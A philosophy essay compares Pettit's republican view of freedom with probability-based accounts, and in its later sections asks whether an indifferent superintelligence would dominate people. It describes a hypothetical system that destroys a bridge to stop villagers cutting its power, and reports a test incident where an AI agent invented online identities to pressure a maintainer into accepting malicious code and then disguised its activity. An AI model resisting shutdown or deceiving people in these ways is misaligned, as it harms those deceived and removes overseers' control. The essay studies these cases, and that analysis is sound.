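A neighbour who owns a bridge and leaves it standing has not blocked anybody. If his power to remove it is still bad for the woman who crosses every day, it may be bad only because he might use it. His power would then be a risk like any other, including those the river poses. Republicans could choose to count only the risks that come from people, but Pettit criticised Berlin for merely stipulating something similar. To explain why the neighbour takes away her freedom and the river does not, Pettit needs the neighbour's power to be bad for some reason besides the chance that he will use it. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that her freedom depends on any such reason.

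### Three bridges

In this invented example, a woman is choosing between three houses, each of which depends on a different bridge. The first bridge has no owner, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a flood will put it out of use. The second has a strict owner, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that he will close it. The third has a kinder owner, and the yearly chance that he will close it is only 1 per cent. No law restrains either owner. A bridge that goes out of use reopens the following January.

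| | Flood-prone bridge | Strict owner's bridge | Kinder owner's bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the crossing in a year | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of losing it at least once in ten years | About 40% | About 40% | About 10% |
| Probability view, if every obstacle counts | Some loss of freedom | The same loss | A fifth of that loss |
| Probability view, if only human obstacles count | No loss | Some loss | A fifth of that loss |
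| Republican view | A risk, but no domination | The same risk, and domination | A smaller risk, and domination |

On the probability view, an unused power reduces freedom only in proportion to the chance of its use. Its holders must still decide which obstacles count. Carter counts only those imposed by other people, so he would say that the flood-prone bridge does not reduce the woman's social freedom, although it leaves her stuck as often as the strict owner would. Someone who combined the probability view with the all-obstacles view would say that these two bridges reduce her freedom equally. On both versions, the kinder owner reduces her freedom much less than the strict one does.

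Republicans say that both owners dominate her, since she crosses either bridge only with its owner's permission. But they need not tell her to take the house by the flood-prone bridge. Pettit says that someone in another agent's power has reason to be concerned about both the probability of interference and the power itself. Let *s* be the badness of living in an owner's power, measured in points of yearly risk. The three bridges then have the following scores, where a higher number is worse.

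$$\text{flood-prone}: 5 \qquad \text{strict owner}: 5+s \qquad \text{kinder owner}: 1+s$$

The flood-prone bridge is better than the strict owner's if *s* is greater than zero, but better than the kinder owner's only if *s* is greater than 4. Pettit does not give *s* a value, and his theory does not require it to be very large. If *s* were infinite, the woman ought to prefer a bridge that floods every other year to one that its owner would close once in a century, but hardly anyone would prefer it. The most plausible republican claim is therefore that *s* is greater than zero, and the way to test it is to compare two bridges that carry the same risk.

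### How an unused power can reduce freedom on the probability view

Carter and Kramer agree with Pettit that a person's freedom depends on more than what other people actually do. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, who also defend a probability-based account of freedom, give the example of a city that forbids white houses. The ban affects a homeowner's freedom well before a constable comes to the door, but the bare possibility of a constable coming some day does not. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, quotes their conclusion that freedom is the absence of any *probable* external impediment to action, rather than any actual or any possible one.

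Carter and Kramer use probability when they measure a person's overall freedom. Moen (2023) explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* that, in their view, a person either has a particular freedom or lacks it, but her overall freedom depends on which *combinations* of actions are open to her and how likely other people are to prevent each combination. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) borrow the philosopher Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to railway lines. Each choice takes her through a junction, after which she may have many lines ahead of her or may be stuck in a siding.

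This allows them to answer Pettit's objection about the prisoner who charms his guard, which Pettit calls "liberation by ingratiation". Kramer replies with an example in which a bully, Barry, stops Ernest from eating an apple but relents after Ernest grovels for a while. In Kramer's view, Ernest does not gain a freedom by grovelling, because he was free all along to grovel now and eat the apple later. But Barry deprives him throughout of the freedom to eat the apple without grovelling.

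The same reasoning distinguishes the strict owner from the river. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that he will close the bridge in a year when the woman doesn't criticise him, and a 25 per cent chance in a year when she does. If she criticises him one year in six, the average is 5 per cent. She then loses the crossing as often as she would to floods, but she has only a 75 per cent chance of being able to criticise the owner and go on crossing. With the flood-prone bridge the chance would be 95 per cent, since criticism doesn't affect the risk of flooding. If we consider both silence and criticism, she loses more under the owner than she does to the river, and we can explain this without saying that his power is bad in itself.

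Carter and Kramer also hold that the slave of a kindly master is normally less free than other people, because even if his master leaves him alone, he is much more likely to suffer interference later. Carter and Shnayderman admit that there could be an exception, but the master would have to be extremely unlikely ever to interfere, whatever the slave did. He would also have to be extremely unlikely to sell the slave, or to die without arranging for his release, and yet refuse to free him now. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic" but accept that the slave in it would be virtually as free as anyone else. Kramer similarly says that a gentle giant who could crush everyone nearby, but spends his days foraging and meditating, dominates his neighbours without making them less free.

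Republicans can object that this makes the slave's unfreedom depend on luck and statistics. Pettit thinks slavery makes people unfree by its nature, whereas Carter and Kramer think only that it very reliably does so. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, stresses that he and Kramer are arguing about the meaning of freedom, not about whether republican policies are acceptable. The two sides would often support the same laws. Kramer points out that the best way to stop people from using oppressive powers is usually to "minimize the accumulation of such powers in the first place".

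To find out whether they disagree about anything else, we need an owner whose decisions don't depend on what the woman says or does. Suppose the strict owner rolls a twenty-sided die every New Year's Day and closes the bridge for the year if it lands on 1. Neither flattering nor insulting him makes any difference. Suppose also that the 5 per cent includes any chance that he will get bored and start deciding for himself. For every combination of things she might do, her prospects are now exactly what they would be with the flood-prone bridge.

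Republicans would say that he still dominates her, because he could put the die away whenever he liked. But I suspect that most readers will feel less strongly about this owner than about Torvald, whose wife has to keep him happy. If so, much of the appeal of the republican examples comes from how a powerful person's decisions depend on other people's behaviour, and the probability view can account for that. This may not explain all of the appeal, since many people would still dislike the man with the die more than the river, and would want to know what gives him the right to roll it.

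### Why Pettit thinks likelihood is the wrong measure

In "Freedom and Probability" (2008), his reply to Goodin and Jackson, Pettit gives likelihood some role. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* explains that he distinguishes agents who already have the power to interfere from agents who might acquire it. Pettit thinks that an agent who already has the power makes somebody unfree even if its use is merely possible, whereas the danger that someone will acquire it matters only to the extent that it is likely. He wants interference to be "inaccessible" to other people, and Moen points out that he means it should not be within their power, however unlikely they are to choose it.

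The reasoning behind this can be put into steps.

1. If an agent has the option of blocking a person's choice, the person can make the choice only if the agent is willing to let her.
2. This is true however likely the agent is to be willing.
3. Someone who can make a choice only if another agent is willing is subject to that agent's will.
4. Being subject to another agent's will is a loss of freedom.
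5. So an agent who has the option of blocking a person's choice makes her less free, however unlikely the agent is to take it.

This explains why Pettit doesn't think a kinder owner can make the woman free. To predict that he will leave the bridge open is to predict what he will want, and republicans object that whether she can cross depends on what he wants. It also explains why Pettit thinks the right laws do more than improve her chances. He compares them to antibodies, whose presence in a person's blood makes her immune to a disease whether or not she ever meets it. Similarly, a law that prevents owners from closing bridges at will makes the woman undominated as soon as it is in force.

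Carter and Kramer would reject the fourth step, and the argument contains no reason for them to accept it. Likewise, the woman can cross the flood-prone bridge only if the weather is good, however likely good weather is. Everyone agrees that the owner differs from the weather in having a will. The steps explain what Pettit thinks is bad about the owner's power, and why a low probability of interference doesn't remove it, but they don't show that it is bad.

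Goldwater tries to avoid the dispute by arguing that a master's power is already a form of interference. A prison wall interferes with a prisoner who sits still in his cell as well as with one who throws himself at it, just as glass is fragile even when nobody is breaking it. A slave, he argues, is interfered with all the time simply because he is a slave, so we don't need to discuss what is merely possible or probable.

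This works well for walls, and for laws that officials would enforce if anyone broke them. It works less well for the kinder owner, because a wall would stop the prisoner if he tried to leave, while the owner would almost certainly let the woman cross. Goldwater could reply that she actually lacks the ability to cross whether or not the owner agrees. But she also lacks the ability to cross the other bridge whether or not it floods, so the question of why dependence on an owner is worse remains.

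Carter and Shnayderman raise a different objection to the view that the mere possibility of constraint makes a person unfree. Their main target is "freedom as independence", a theory that Christian List and Laura Valentini proposed in 2016. List and Valentini agree with republicans that a person is free only if nobody could easily constrain her, but they count fair constraints as well as arbitrary ones. Carter and Shnayderman imagine a man called Mark whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps. She has no wish to, but if she stabbed him, he could never do anything again. The theory therefore implies that Mark has no freedom at all. Worse, it implies that he is no freer than a man whose wife is about to stab him.

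Pettit can avoid this result because he says a power is arbitrary only if its holder can use it with impunity, and Mark's wife would go to prison. Carter and Shnayderman allow him this answer but find it odd. A stabbing takes away the victim's freedom whether or not the police catch anyone, so it is hard to see why the possibility of a stabbing should matter only if the stabbing would go unpunished.

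Another question is how certain punishment has to be. Keith Dowding objects that people often get away with breaking the law. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett, who are republicans, concede that it is generally impossible to make everyone safe from unpunished interference. Moen reports that they ask instead for common knowledge that people are *generally* punished. This standard is sensible, but it depends on probability. If a 90 per cent chance of prison is enough to stop Mark's wife from dominating him, republicans are relying on likelihood to decide whether she has the power they object to. They can still refuse to consider how likely she is to want to use it.

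Pettit's distinction between two grounds for concern helps him more with another of Carter and Shnayderman's examples. The Patriot Act gave American officials new powers over everyone in the country. Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, and Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics. If only the possibility of interference mattered, the act would have reduced their freedom equally, which seems wrong. On Pettit's account, officials have the same power over both men, but Musa has far more reason to worry that they will use it. Someone who measures freedom by the probability of interference would agree about Musa but say that Joe has lost almost no freedom.

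### The objection that everyone is already dominated

Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny think the republican view has a much worse problem with possibility, which Simpson's young Dalit at the well illustrates. Simpson also argues from two more abstract cases, each with three masters and a slave. None of the masters is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two could do it together. In Nearly Coordinated Masters, one master is eager to interfere, but the other two are kind and refuse to help. In Non-Coordinating Masters, all three are kind.

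1. In the nearly coordinated case, the slave is dominated, because either of the kind masters could bring about interference simply by changing his mind.
2. The non-coordinating case differs only in that the eager master has become kind.
3. On Pettit's own view, kindness never frees anyone.
4. So the slave is also dominated in the non-coordinating case.
5. Everybody who lives in society is in a similar position, because there are always other people who could overpower her if they acted together.
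6. So everybody is dominated, and republican freedom is impossible.

Simpson supports the fourth step by pointing out that in both cases the slave would be wise to ingratiate himself with his masters. Pettit treats the need for ingratiation as a mark of unfreedom, so he should treat it as one here too.

The natural reply is that no master in the non-coordinating case can interfere at will, since each would need a partner and has none. A test that Kolodny suggested on behalf of republicans supports this. Under the test, an agent can interfere with you at will if the interference would happen once that agent decided on it and everyone else's will stayed the same. None of the three kind masters meets this condition, because the other two would refuse to join in.

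But Simpson thinks the test overlooks powers that people have only as a group. Suppose some holidaymakers see a swimmer in trouble. None of them can rescue him alone, but they could reach him by forming a human chain. If somebody shouts "Can we save him?", it would be wrong to answer no just because the chain does not exist yet. Simpson therefore adds a test of what would happen if *all* the members of a group decided to act together, and the three kind masters fail it.

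Pettit cannot easily deny that such powers exist, because he relies on one. He says that the people can keep the state from dominating them by being ready to resist it, and no citizen can resist a state alone. Simpson concludes that either the people can restrain the state, in which case they can also crush any one of their number, or they cannot, in which case the state dominates everyone. Kolodny argues similarly in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that you would plainly suffer interference if every other will, including those of companies and states, turned against you. He thinks republicans must infer that you are dominated now.

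### Powers that agents have and powers that might arise

In a paper for a colloquium at New York University in September 2026, Pettit replied that Simpson and Kolodny confuse two kinds of possibility. If it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, that agent dominates you now, however unlikely it is to act. If it is only possible *that* an agent with such a power will come into existence, or that an existing agent will acquire it, you are at risk of domination and should worry in proportion to the probability, but nobody dominates you yet.

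Suppose a company is thinking of buying a village bridge that nobody owns. On Pettit's view, the villagers face a risk before the sale and domination after it, even if the chance of closure is the same. People who could combine against you are like the company before the sale, because until they form a group that can act, there is no agent that can interfere.

Pettit also relies on his condition that an agent must know it can interfere in order to dominate. This has an odd consequence for groups. In one of his examples, you walk into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate you if each knows that the others would back him up if he taunted you or told you to get out. But if each wrongly believed he was the only racist there, Pettit would have to say that they did not dominate you, even though they would all be glad to see you thrown out.

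Kolodny answers that ignorance is hardly the kind of external constraint that should satisfy republicans, and that the group's power will probably come to light. Pettit thinks the first point is irrelevant and readily accepts the second, since it shows only that domination is likely to arise. He is right that ignorance can take away an ability, just as a man who doesn't know the combination cannot open a lock. But the customers in the café might discover one another's views as soon as one of them sniggered. The most serious danger you face there comes from how easily they could make this discovery, and Pettit has to treat that danger as a matter of probability, as Carter and Kramer would.

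Pettit now agrees that the people who restrain the state form a kind of collective agent, but he distinguishes groups that can make plans from groups that can only follow them. A town council can decide how to handle a new problem, while a team of lifeguards may have only a few prepared responses, such as one for a swimmer with cramp and another for a swimmer caught in a current. He thinks the people are more like the lifeguards, because they have procedures for electing representatives and challenging the government but none for targeting a particular citizen.

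Kolodny objects that the people would not need a new plan to persecute someone, since they could just stop restraining the state and let it persecute that person. Pettit replies that a plan for restraining the state does not give the people a plan for ending that restraint. A rule that tells drivers to keep left does not give them a way to decide together to stop. This seems right, though some groups need very little planning. In a village where people remember lynchings, everyone knows how one starts. And if an electoral system lets a majority vote for a party that promises to persecute a minority, voters already have a procedure they can use against that minority. Pettit would answer that a good constitution forbids laws that persecute minorities, but then his reply depends on the constitution being upheld.

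This answers Simpson at least in part, since it defeats the claim that everyone is dominated merely because others could conceivably combine. It also gives Pettit a way to reject the fourth step of the argument about the masters. When all three masters are kind, each one's refusal to help is an external check on the other two. The others protect the slave from each master, much as the police protect the woman from her neighbour. A master's kindness does not free the slave from that master if he could act alone, but it can deprive the others of a partner they need.

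Simpson can reply that nothing outside the group checks the three masters together. But this matters only if the three together are an agent, and Pettit denies that they are. His answer is consistent, but it implies that the slave of one kind master is unfree while the slave of three kind masters, each of whom needs another's help to interfere, may be free. If both slaves were equally unlikely to suffer interference, the slave of three probably would not feel much better off. Someone who already thinks that subjection to a single will is a special evil can accept this result, but for someone who doubts it, the cases are another reason to judge freedom by the probability of interference instead.

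The distinction also does not exclude remote threats from agents who already exist. Gaus imagines a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept some nuclear missiles through the 1990s because he enjoyed maintaining them, and who knew he could launch them. Gaus finds it absurd to say that his own freedom increased when the general gave up this hobby. Lovett and Christopher McCammon try to exclude such cases by saying that people can dominate one another only within a social relationship, in which each takes account of what the other might do. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this limit, since people can depend on someone they have never heard of, and accepts that the general makes people less free. On this account, the institutions that let him keep the missiles are defective.

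This position is consistent with republicanism, and it is less absurd than Gaus suggests, because few people would be content to leave the missiles where they were. But a defender of probability can also explain that reaction, since even a tiny chance of a nuclear launch is worth removing when millions of people would die.

### Kolodny's alternative

Kolodny thinks both sides have misunderstood what is wrong with having a master. In his view the evil is subordination, and he suggests that our dislike of it descends from the pecking orders of other social animals. As Pettit explains the theory, a person may be subordinate because someone has power over her, because someone has more power than she does over third parties, or because other people give her less regard for no good reason.

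Subordination requires both unequal power and some response to it from the people involved. In Kolodny's example, Hyman has more power than Loman. Hyman subordinates Loman if he uses his power, if he welcomes it or exploits it by accepting gifts meant to placate him, or if Loman submits by feeling anxious about it or grateful that Hyman has spared him. The relation is objectionable only when nothing tempers it. An inequality is less serious if it is brief, confined to one part of life or easy to escape, or if the two people are equals in some deeper way.

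On this theory, the size of *s* depends on the kind of relationship an owner's power creates. If the strict owner enjoys making the woman ask nicely, she has a complaint that she would not have about an equally risky river. If the kinder owner is embarrassed by his power and she never thinks about it, she may have no such complaint about him, although Pettit would say that he dominates her.

Pettit thinks Kolodny's account makes the remedy too easy. Torvald could stop subordinating Nora by regretting his legal power over her and never using it, even if the law stayed the same. Nora could also end the subordination by becoming indifferent or defiant, so she would be partly to blame if she didn't. These results are uncomfortable for a theory meant to explain what is wrong with a patriarchal marriage, and they are close to the one Berlin found absurd in the case of the contented prisoner. Kolodny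 can say that defiance is difficult for someone in Nora's position and that the law should reduce the inequality anyway, but he cannot say, as Pettit does, that her complaint is met only if the law changes.

The famous examples cannot settle whether Pettit or Kolodny is right. Jake Zuehl, whom Pettit quotes, says that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning there is more than enough wrong with them to support several theories. Cases where the person with power does not have the higher rank are more useful. Suppose a poor toll-keeper can refuse to let a rich landowner cross a bridge. Pettit would say that the toll-keeper dominates her in that choice, while Kolodny could say that nobody would think of her as his inferior. If the landowner has a serious complaint about the toll-keeper's power, it must be about something other than her rank.

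Kolodny and Pettit also disagree about what can commit this wrong, though both exclude rivers. Pettit thinks any agent with a will, including a company or a state, can dominate people. Kolodny says that only one natural person can subordinate another, and he considers it "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body. So if a company buys the village bridge and can close it at will, Pettit would say that it dominates the villagers just as the neighbour would, while Kolodny would say that it can no more subordinate them than the river can. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable too, but he thinks inferiority to another person is the more obvious evil.

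Kolodny can still direct the complaint at people. He says the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and a citizen may stand below the officials who make its decisions. The villagers might likewise complain that they stand below the company's directors. But their complaint would depend on whether somebody in particular was in charge. If the directors had bound themselves to a closing policy that none of them could now alter, or had handed the decision to a machine that no person directed, Kolodny would have to look for a superior elsewhere or say that the villagers had a different complaint.

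## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would be a dominating agent or a natural limit

If a company hands control of its bridge to a machine that no person directs, the villagers who need the bridge no longer have a person in control of it to complain about. They could complain that the machine dominates them, if such a machine can dominate anyone. Or they could treat it as a natural limit, like the river, and plan around it.

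The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a machine superintelligent if it far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking they care about. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) retells his best-known example, in which a machine built to manufacture paperclips uses its makers as raw material. In Sparrow's version, the machine doesn't realise that this defeats the purpose of having paperclips. A less capable machine might make that mistake, but a superintelligent one would presumably understand its makers' purpose and carry on regardless, because its goal is only to make paperclips. The difference matters to republicans, who ask what an agent knows as well as what it wants.

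An indifferent superintelligence has goals that give human interests no weight, positive or negative. It still has reasons to keep track of people, because they own things it could use and may try to stop it.

A system like this might run paperclip factories in the hills above the woman's valley, where the only road out crosses a steel bridge. In the scrap case, the system takes the bridge for its metal. It predicts that this will strand the villagers, but the prediction doesn't affect what it does. In the shutdown case, some villagers set out across the bridge to cut off the system's electricity, and it takes the bridge down to stop them. In the spared case, the system could take the bridge any day, but the steel isn't worth the trip, and the woman crosses every morning.

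The scrap case may remind readers of the flood, the shutdown case of the neighbour with the saw, and the spared case of the owner who leaves his bridge standing. We can test these resemblances by taking Pettit's conditions for domination one at a time.

### Pettit's conditions in the three cases

Pettit's September 2026 paper gives an undemanding account of agency. A system counts as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. It doesn't have to succeed every time, and it doesn't need consciousness, feelings or a body of its own, since Pettit applies the account to town councils and teams of lifeguards. A system that located steel, planned how to fetch it and changed the plan after a landslide would qualify easily, but the river would not, because it reaches the sea without representing anything. A philosopher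 who denied that any machine has representations would class the system with the river, but would then have to explain how it could outperform people at thinking without having representations.

Pettit also holds that an agent dominates only if it knows that it can interfere. The system knows this in the scrap and shutdown cases. It also knows this in the spared case if it has judged that the steel isn't worth the trip and is aware that people cross the bridge. But its map might show every bridge in the country and no people. It would then begin to dominate the woman only when it first registered that somebody used the bridge, even though nothing in her life would look different. Such ignorance is unlikely in a system that outthinks people, because they could easily switch off a system that couldn't predict what they might do.

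Taking the bridge removes an option, the plainest kind of interference on Pettit's list. In the scrap case, the system does this knowingly but without meaning to hinder anyone, like the indifferent dictator who diverted the rivers for his fountains. In the shutdown case, the system strands the villagers to protect its electricity. This meets even the intention test, the narrowest of the four tests for obstacles that people cause, although the system is still indifferent to the villagers.

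The scrap case is less clear if the system instead buys steel lawfully until the village can't afford to repair its bridge. It then looks a lot like a competitor, and Pettit doesn't count mere competition as interference. An indifferent system might therefore leave people very short of what they need without clearly interfering with them under his definition. It would still dominate them if it could take the steel whenever buying became inconvenient.

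It is also unclear whether a machine can interfere culpably, as the quarry owner did when he skipped the survey. If it makes no sense to blame the system for failing to find something out, it interferes only when it knows what it is doing to people. A system that never predicted its effects on human beings would then interfere with nobody, however many bridges it took. In that case, only whoever designed the system that way could be culpable.

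The last condition is that the people affected have no control over the power. Here the argument assumes that a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit its power, which Sparrow calls an "article of faith" among writers on the subject. If that assumption were false, and the villagers shared a switch that reliably worked, the system could interfere with them only for as long as they let it, like the friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes and gives them back on request.

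The shutdown case is the worst of the three because the switch was the villagers' only check on the system. Losing the ability to cut off a factory's electricity may not seem like much, since doing so is hardly a basic liberty and the law normally forbids it. But once the villagers can't reach the switch, the system can interfere with every other choice they make, and nobody can stop it. The system blocks the switch in order to remove that check, whereas a flood that carries away a dyke has no such purpose.

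| | Scrap | Shutdown | Spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system an agent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it know it can interfere? | Yes | Yes | Only if it knows that people use the bridge |
| Does it interfere? | Yes, as a side effect | Yes, as a means | No |
| Can the villagers check it? | No | Not any longer | No |
| Verdict on Pettit's conditions | Interference and domination | Interference and domination | Domination, if the system knows its power |

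### An AI agent that deceived somebody to finish a task

The shutdown case assumes that a system can set out to obstruct particular people without having any goal that concerns them. The August 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a small real example. To solve a cyber-security puzzle in a test, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

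Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, and the agent tried to do this to a particular person because that person was an obstacle to a solution. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Unlike the agent, a river doesn't adjust to what the people in its way believe. The incident therefore supports one premise of the shutdown case, that an agent can come to deceive people as a means to a goal that has nothing to do with them.

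The incident is much weaker evidence about anything larger. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and most of them came from a single line of activity by one agent. The testers had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off filters against misuse, and AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. The maintainer could say no, so the agent had far less power than the system in the hills. We also can't learn from the incident what goals a superintelligence would have, or whether anyone will build one.

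It is also unclear whether the agent knew that it was deceiving a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed the model responsible, Anthropic's Mythos 5, in simulated copies of the original test. It often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were simulated too. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. If the agent believed that the maintainer was fictional, it didn't knowingly interfere with a real person's choice. We would call a human culpable for persuading himself of this on such poor grounds, but it is hard to know whether the word applies to a model.

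### The argument from power

The main argument that an indifferent superintelligence would dominate people is that domination depends on an agent's power, while indifference is a fact about its motive. Republicans think that the neighbour who owns the bridge dominates the woman whether he hates her or is fond of her. An indifferent owner falls between the two, so it would be strange if he did not dominate her as well. Pettit puts an indifferent will alongside a hostile one in his tough-luck test for governments.

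The argument can be set out as follows.

1. An agent dominates people if it knows that it can interfere in their choices at will and they have no control over its power.
2. An agent can meet this condition whatever it feels about them, and whether or not it ever interferes.
3. An indifferent superintelligence would be an agent that met this condition.
4. So an indifferent superintelligence would dominate people, even if it left them alone.

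Someone who measures freedom by the probability of interference will reject the first step or deny that this sort of domination reduces freedom. Anyone who accepts Pettit's view of the kindly master has to look for a fault in the third step.

Sparrow applies the same reasoning to a friendly superintelligence. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers took control, people would survive at their sufferance, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many who worry about this have tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly, so that it keeps serving human interests or at least considers them. Sparrow argues that success wouldn't make people free, because even a pet with a kind owner can do as it likes only for as long as the owner allows.

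Sparrow considers several ways in which a superintelligence's friendliness might make a difference. A friendly system might interfere only when doing so was in people's interests, but a benevolent dictator who did the same would still be a dictator. It might also ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions, like a civil service. Sparrow takes this possibility more seriously. On the republican view, he says, people can be free under a powerful government if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that it has to justify what it does and citizens can check it if its reasons don't convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. People could never remove a superintelligence, so they would have no such check on it even if it listened to them for a thousand years.

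The argument is easier to make about an indifferent system than about a friendly one, for which Sparrow has to explain why a machine that serves people's interests still has arbitrary power over them. If engineers could somehow force a friendly system to track those interests, its power might not be arbitrary by Pettit's early test, but it would be by his later one, which requires people to control that power. Nothing constrains an indifferent system's power, so it is arbitrary by both tests and by Frank Lovett's.

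The comparison with pets doesn't fit an indifferent superintelligence, because an owner takes an interest in a pet. Sparrow expects people to pander to a friendly superintelligence much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them. The villagers can't win the affection of an indifferent one. They might stay useful to it or keep out of its way, but their position is more like that of mice in a barn that the farmer hasn't bothered to clear. Even if they have little reason to defer to the system, they have good reason to fear it, and fear alone is enough to fail Pettit's eyeball test.

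The change does make the spared case less vivid, because nobody has to keep the system happy the way Nora has to keep Torvald happy. Readers who were not much troubled by the bridge owner with the die may not be much troubled by the system either, even if they agree that Pettit's definition covers it. The shutdown case is different because the system's conduct there does depend on what the villagers do. They can keep their bridge only if they give up trying to control the system.

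### Whether something beyond blame can dominate

The first reason to call the system a natural limit is that people would have to deal with it as they deal with natural hazards. The villagers can't shame it or, if it is powerful enough, sue it. They might persuade it that the woman has a right to cross, but this would make no difference to what it does. They would do better to keep a boat, store food and watch for signs that the system needs steel, much as people who live near a volcano prepare for an eruption.

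In republican terms, if non-domination is a standing that people give one another by accepting each other's rights, an indifferent superintelligence seems to be outside that relationship and so unable to deny a person this standing, just as a river is.

The argument about appeal supports the opposite conclusion. Sparrow quotes Pettit's suggestion that a decision need not be arbitrary if people can more or less effectively contest it. A power that no appeal can affect is therefore an especially clear case of arbitrary power. Slaves whose masters refused to hear any complaint were still dominated, not merely exposed to a natural hazard. The argument about standing has the same weakness, because a master who could never accept his slave as an equal would still be the slave's master. That argument does show that the remedy would be different. Since nobody can free the villagers by getting the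 system to respect them, they would need control over it or enough distance from it.

The part about blame is harder to answer. Pettit doesn't require interference to be wrong, so an agent can interfere without deserving blame. But a tiger lying beside the ford seems to meet his standard for agency, since it pursues its goals fairly reliably, guided by what it sees and smells. Most people would still class it with the flood, as a natural limit. If they are right, something besides agency must distinguish the neighbour from the tiger.

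One explanation is that the tiger doesn't know it is closing an option for anyone. Another is that nobody can hold a tiger to account. On the first explanation, the superintelligence is like the neighbour, because it knows exactly what the woman could have done, while on the second it is like the tiger. One way to choose between them is to imagine that a brain injury has left the neighbour unable to understand why anyone should consider other people, although he still knows what they want and how to stop them. We may no longer blame him. Yet if he owns the bridge and no law restrains him, the woman can cross only when he lets her, so he still seems to dominate her.

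This favours, but doesn't prove, the explanation in terms of knowledge, which also fits Pettit's requirement that a dominating agent know its power. Someone could object that we still think of the injured man as a member of the community, so our reaction to him shouldn't guide us about a thing that was never a member. But this objection adds a condition about moral community to Pettit's theory, which he states in terms of agents, including committees.

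### Fixed goals

Another argument for treating the system as a natural limit is that, if its goals are fixed, it might seem unable to act arbitrarily. In a passage from *Republicanism* that Sparrow quotes, Pettit says that someone acts on an arbitrary basis if they were in a position to choose the act or not, "at their pleasure".

1. Power to interfere is arbitrary only if its holder can use it or not at its pleasure.
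2. A system with fixed goals always does what it calculates will serve them best.
3. So such a system can never interfere or refrain at its pleasure.
4. So its power is not arbitrary, and it does not dominate anyone.

The second step is plausible for some machines. A barrier that closes the road at ten every night makes no decisions, so its timer doesn't dominate the villagers, though whoever sets the timer might. But a fixed goal leaves far more to decide than a fixed timetable does. The system has to judge whether the bridge is worth taking, using its own estimates of how much steel it needs, where else it could find some and what the villagers might do. Similarly, a miser who can't help loving money will always want to profit from his bridge, but each week he decides whether to raise the toll, shut the bridge for repairs or sell it for scrap. The woman depends on those decisions even though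 she could predict his motive.

The argument would also apply to a machine whose fixed goal was to keep people in captivity. Such a machine would lock them up, hunt down anyone who escaped and punish the ringleaders. It could not want to stop, just as the paperclip machine could not want to spare the bridge, so the same four steps would imply that it dominated nobody. Hardly anyone would accept this, so "at their pleasure" can't mean that the agent must be able to change its deepest aims. The phrase more plausibly means that what happens depends on the agent's decision, over which the people affected have no control.

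In Sparrow's view, even a guarantee that a friendly system will never want to harm people doesn't make them free, because the system could still harm them if it wanted to. To preserve their freedom, its design would have to make such a desire impossible, and he is unsure whether a system with this built-in limit would still be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and this doesn't stop us from being agents. Luck allows that a much larger set of impossible desires might stop something from being an agent.

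Luck seems right that one fixed limit is compatible with agency. Pettit's account requires an agent to pursue its goals well, not to be able to change them. On this account, a system that could never give up making paperclips would be no less an agent than a human being, though it might be a narrower one.

Sparrow's difficult question about friendly systems hardly arises for an indifferent one. He admits that a supremely powerful machine guaranteed never to want to harm people stretches republican ideas about liberty to their limits, because it is unclear in what sense it *could* harm them. In the spared case, there is no such guarantee. The system leaves the bridge alone only because the steel isn't worth the trip. If its other supplies ran low, it would take the bridge without any change in its goals. Fixing those goals forever would therefore not protect the woman, since nothing in them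 counts against stranding her.

### Kolodny's restriction to natural persons

Niko Kolodny's theory seems to offer the quickest way to exclude machines, because he holds that only an individual, natural person can subordinate another, and a superintelligence is not a natural person. When Kolodny and Pettit write about an "artificial person" or an "artificial" will, they mean a corporate body such as a company or a state, not artificial intelligence. Kolodny's remark that it is a category mistake to rank a person below a collective body is likewise not about computers.

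Kolodny's reason for that remark doesn't carry over directly either, because a superintelligence might be a single system, and then the difficulty of comparing one person with a group wouldn't arise. But other parts of his theory probably rule out subordination to one. As Pettit reports, Kolodny thinks that subordination can occur only between those who interact in "genuine relationships". One form of subordination is a lack of the respect, courtesy and willingness to help that people in the same group give one another. The system in the hills belongs to no such group, and in the spared case it has no dealings with the woman.

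Kolodny would probably say that an indifferent superintelligence couldn't subordinate anyone. This poses some difficulty for Sparrow, who writes about pets, superiors and the loss of equality as well as power. If those words refer to social rank, Kolodny's theory explains them better than Pettit's does, and they don't apply to an indifferent machine.

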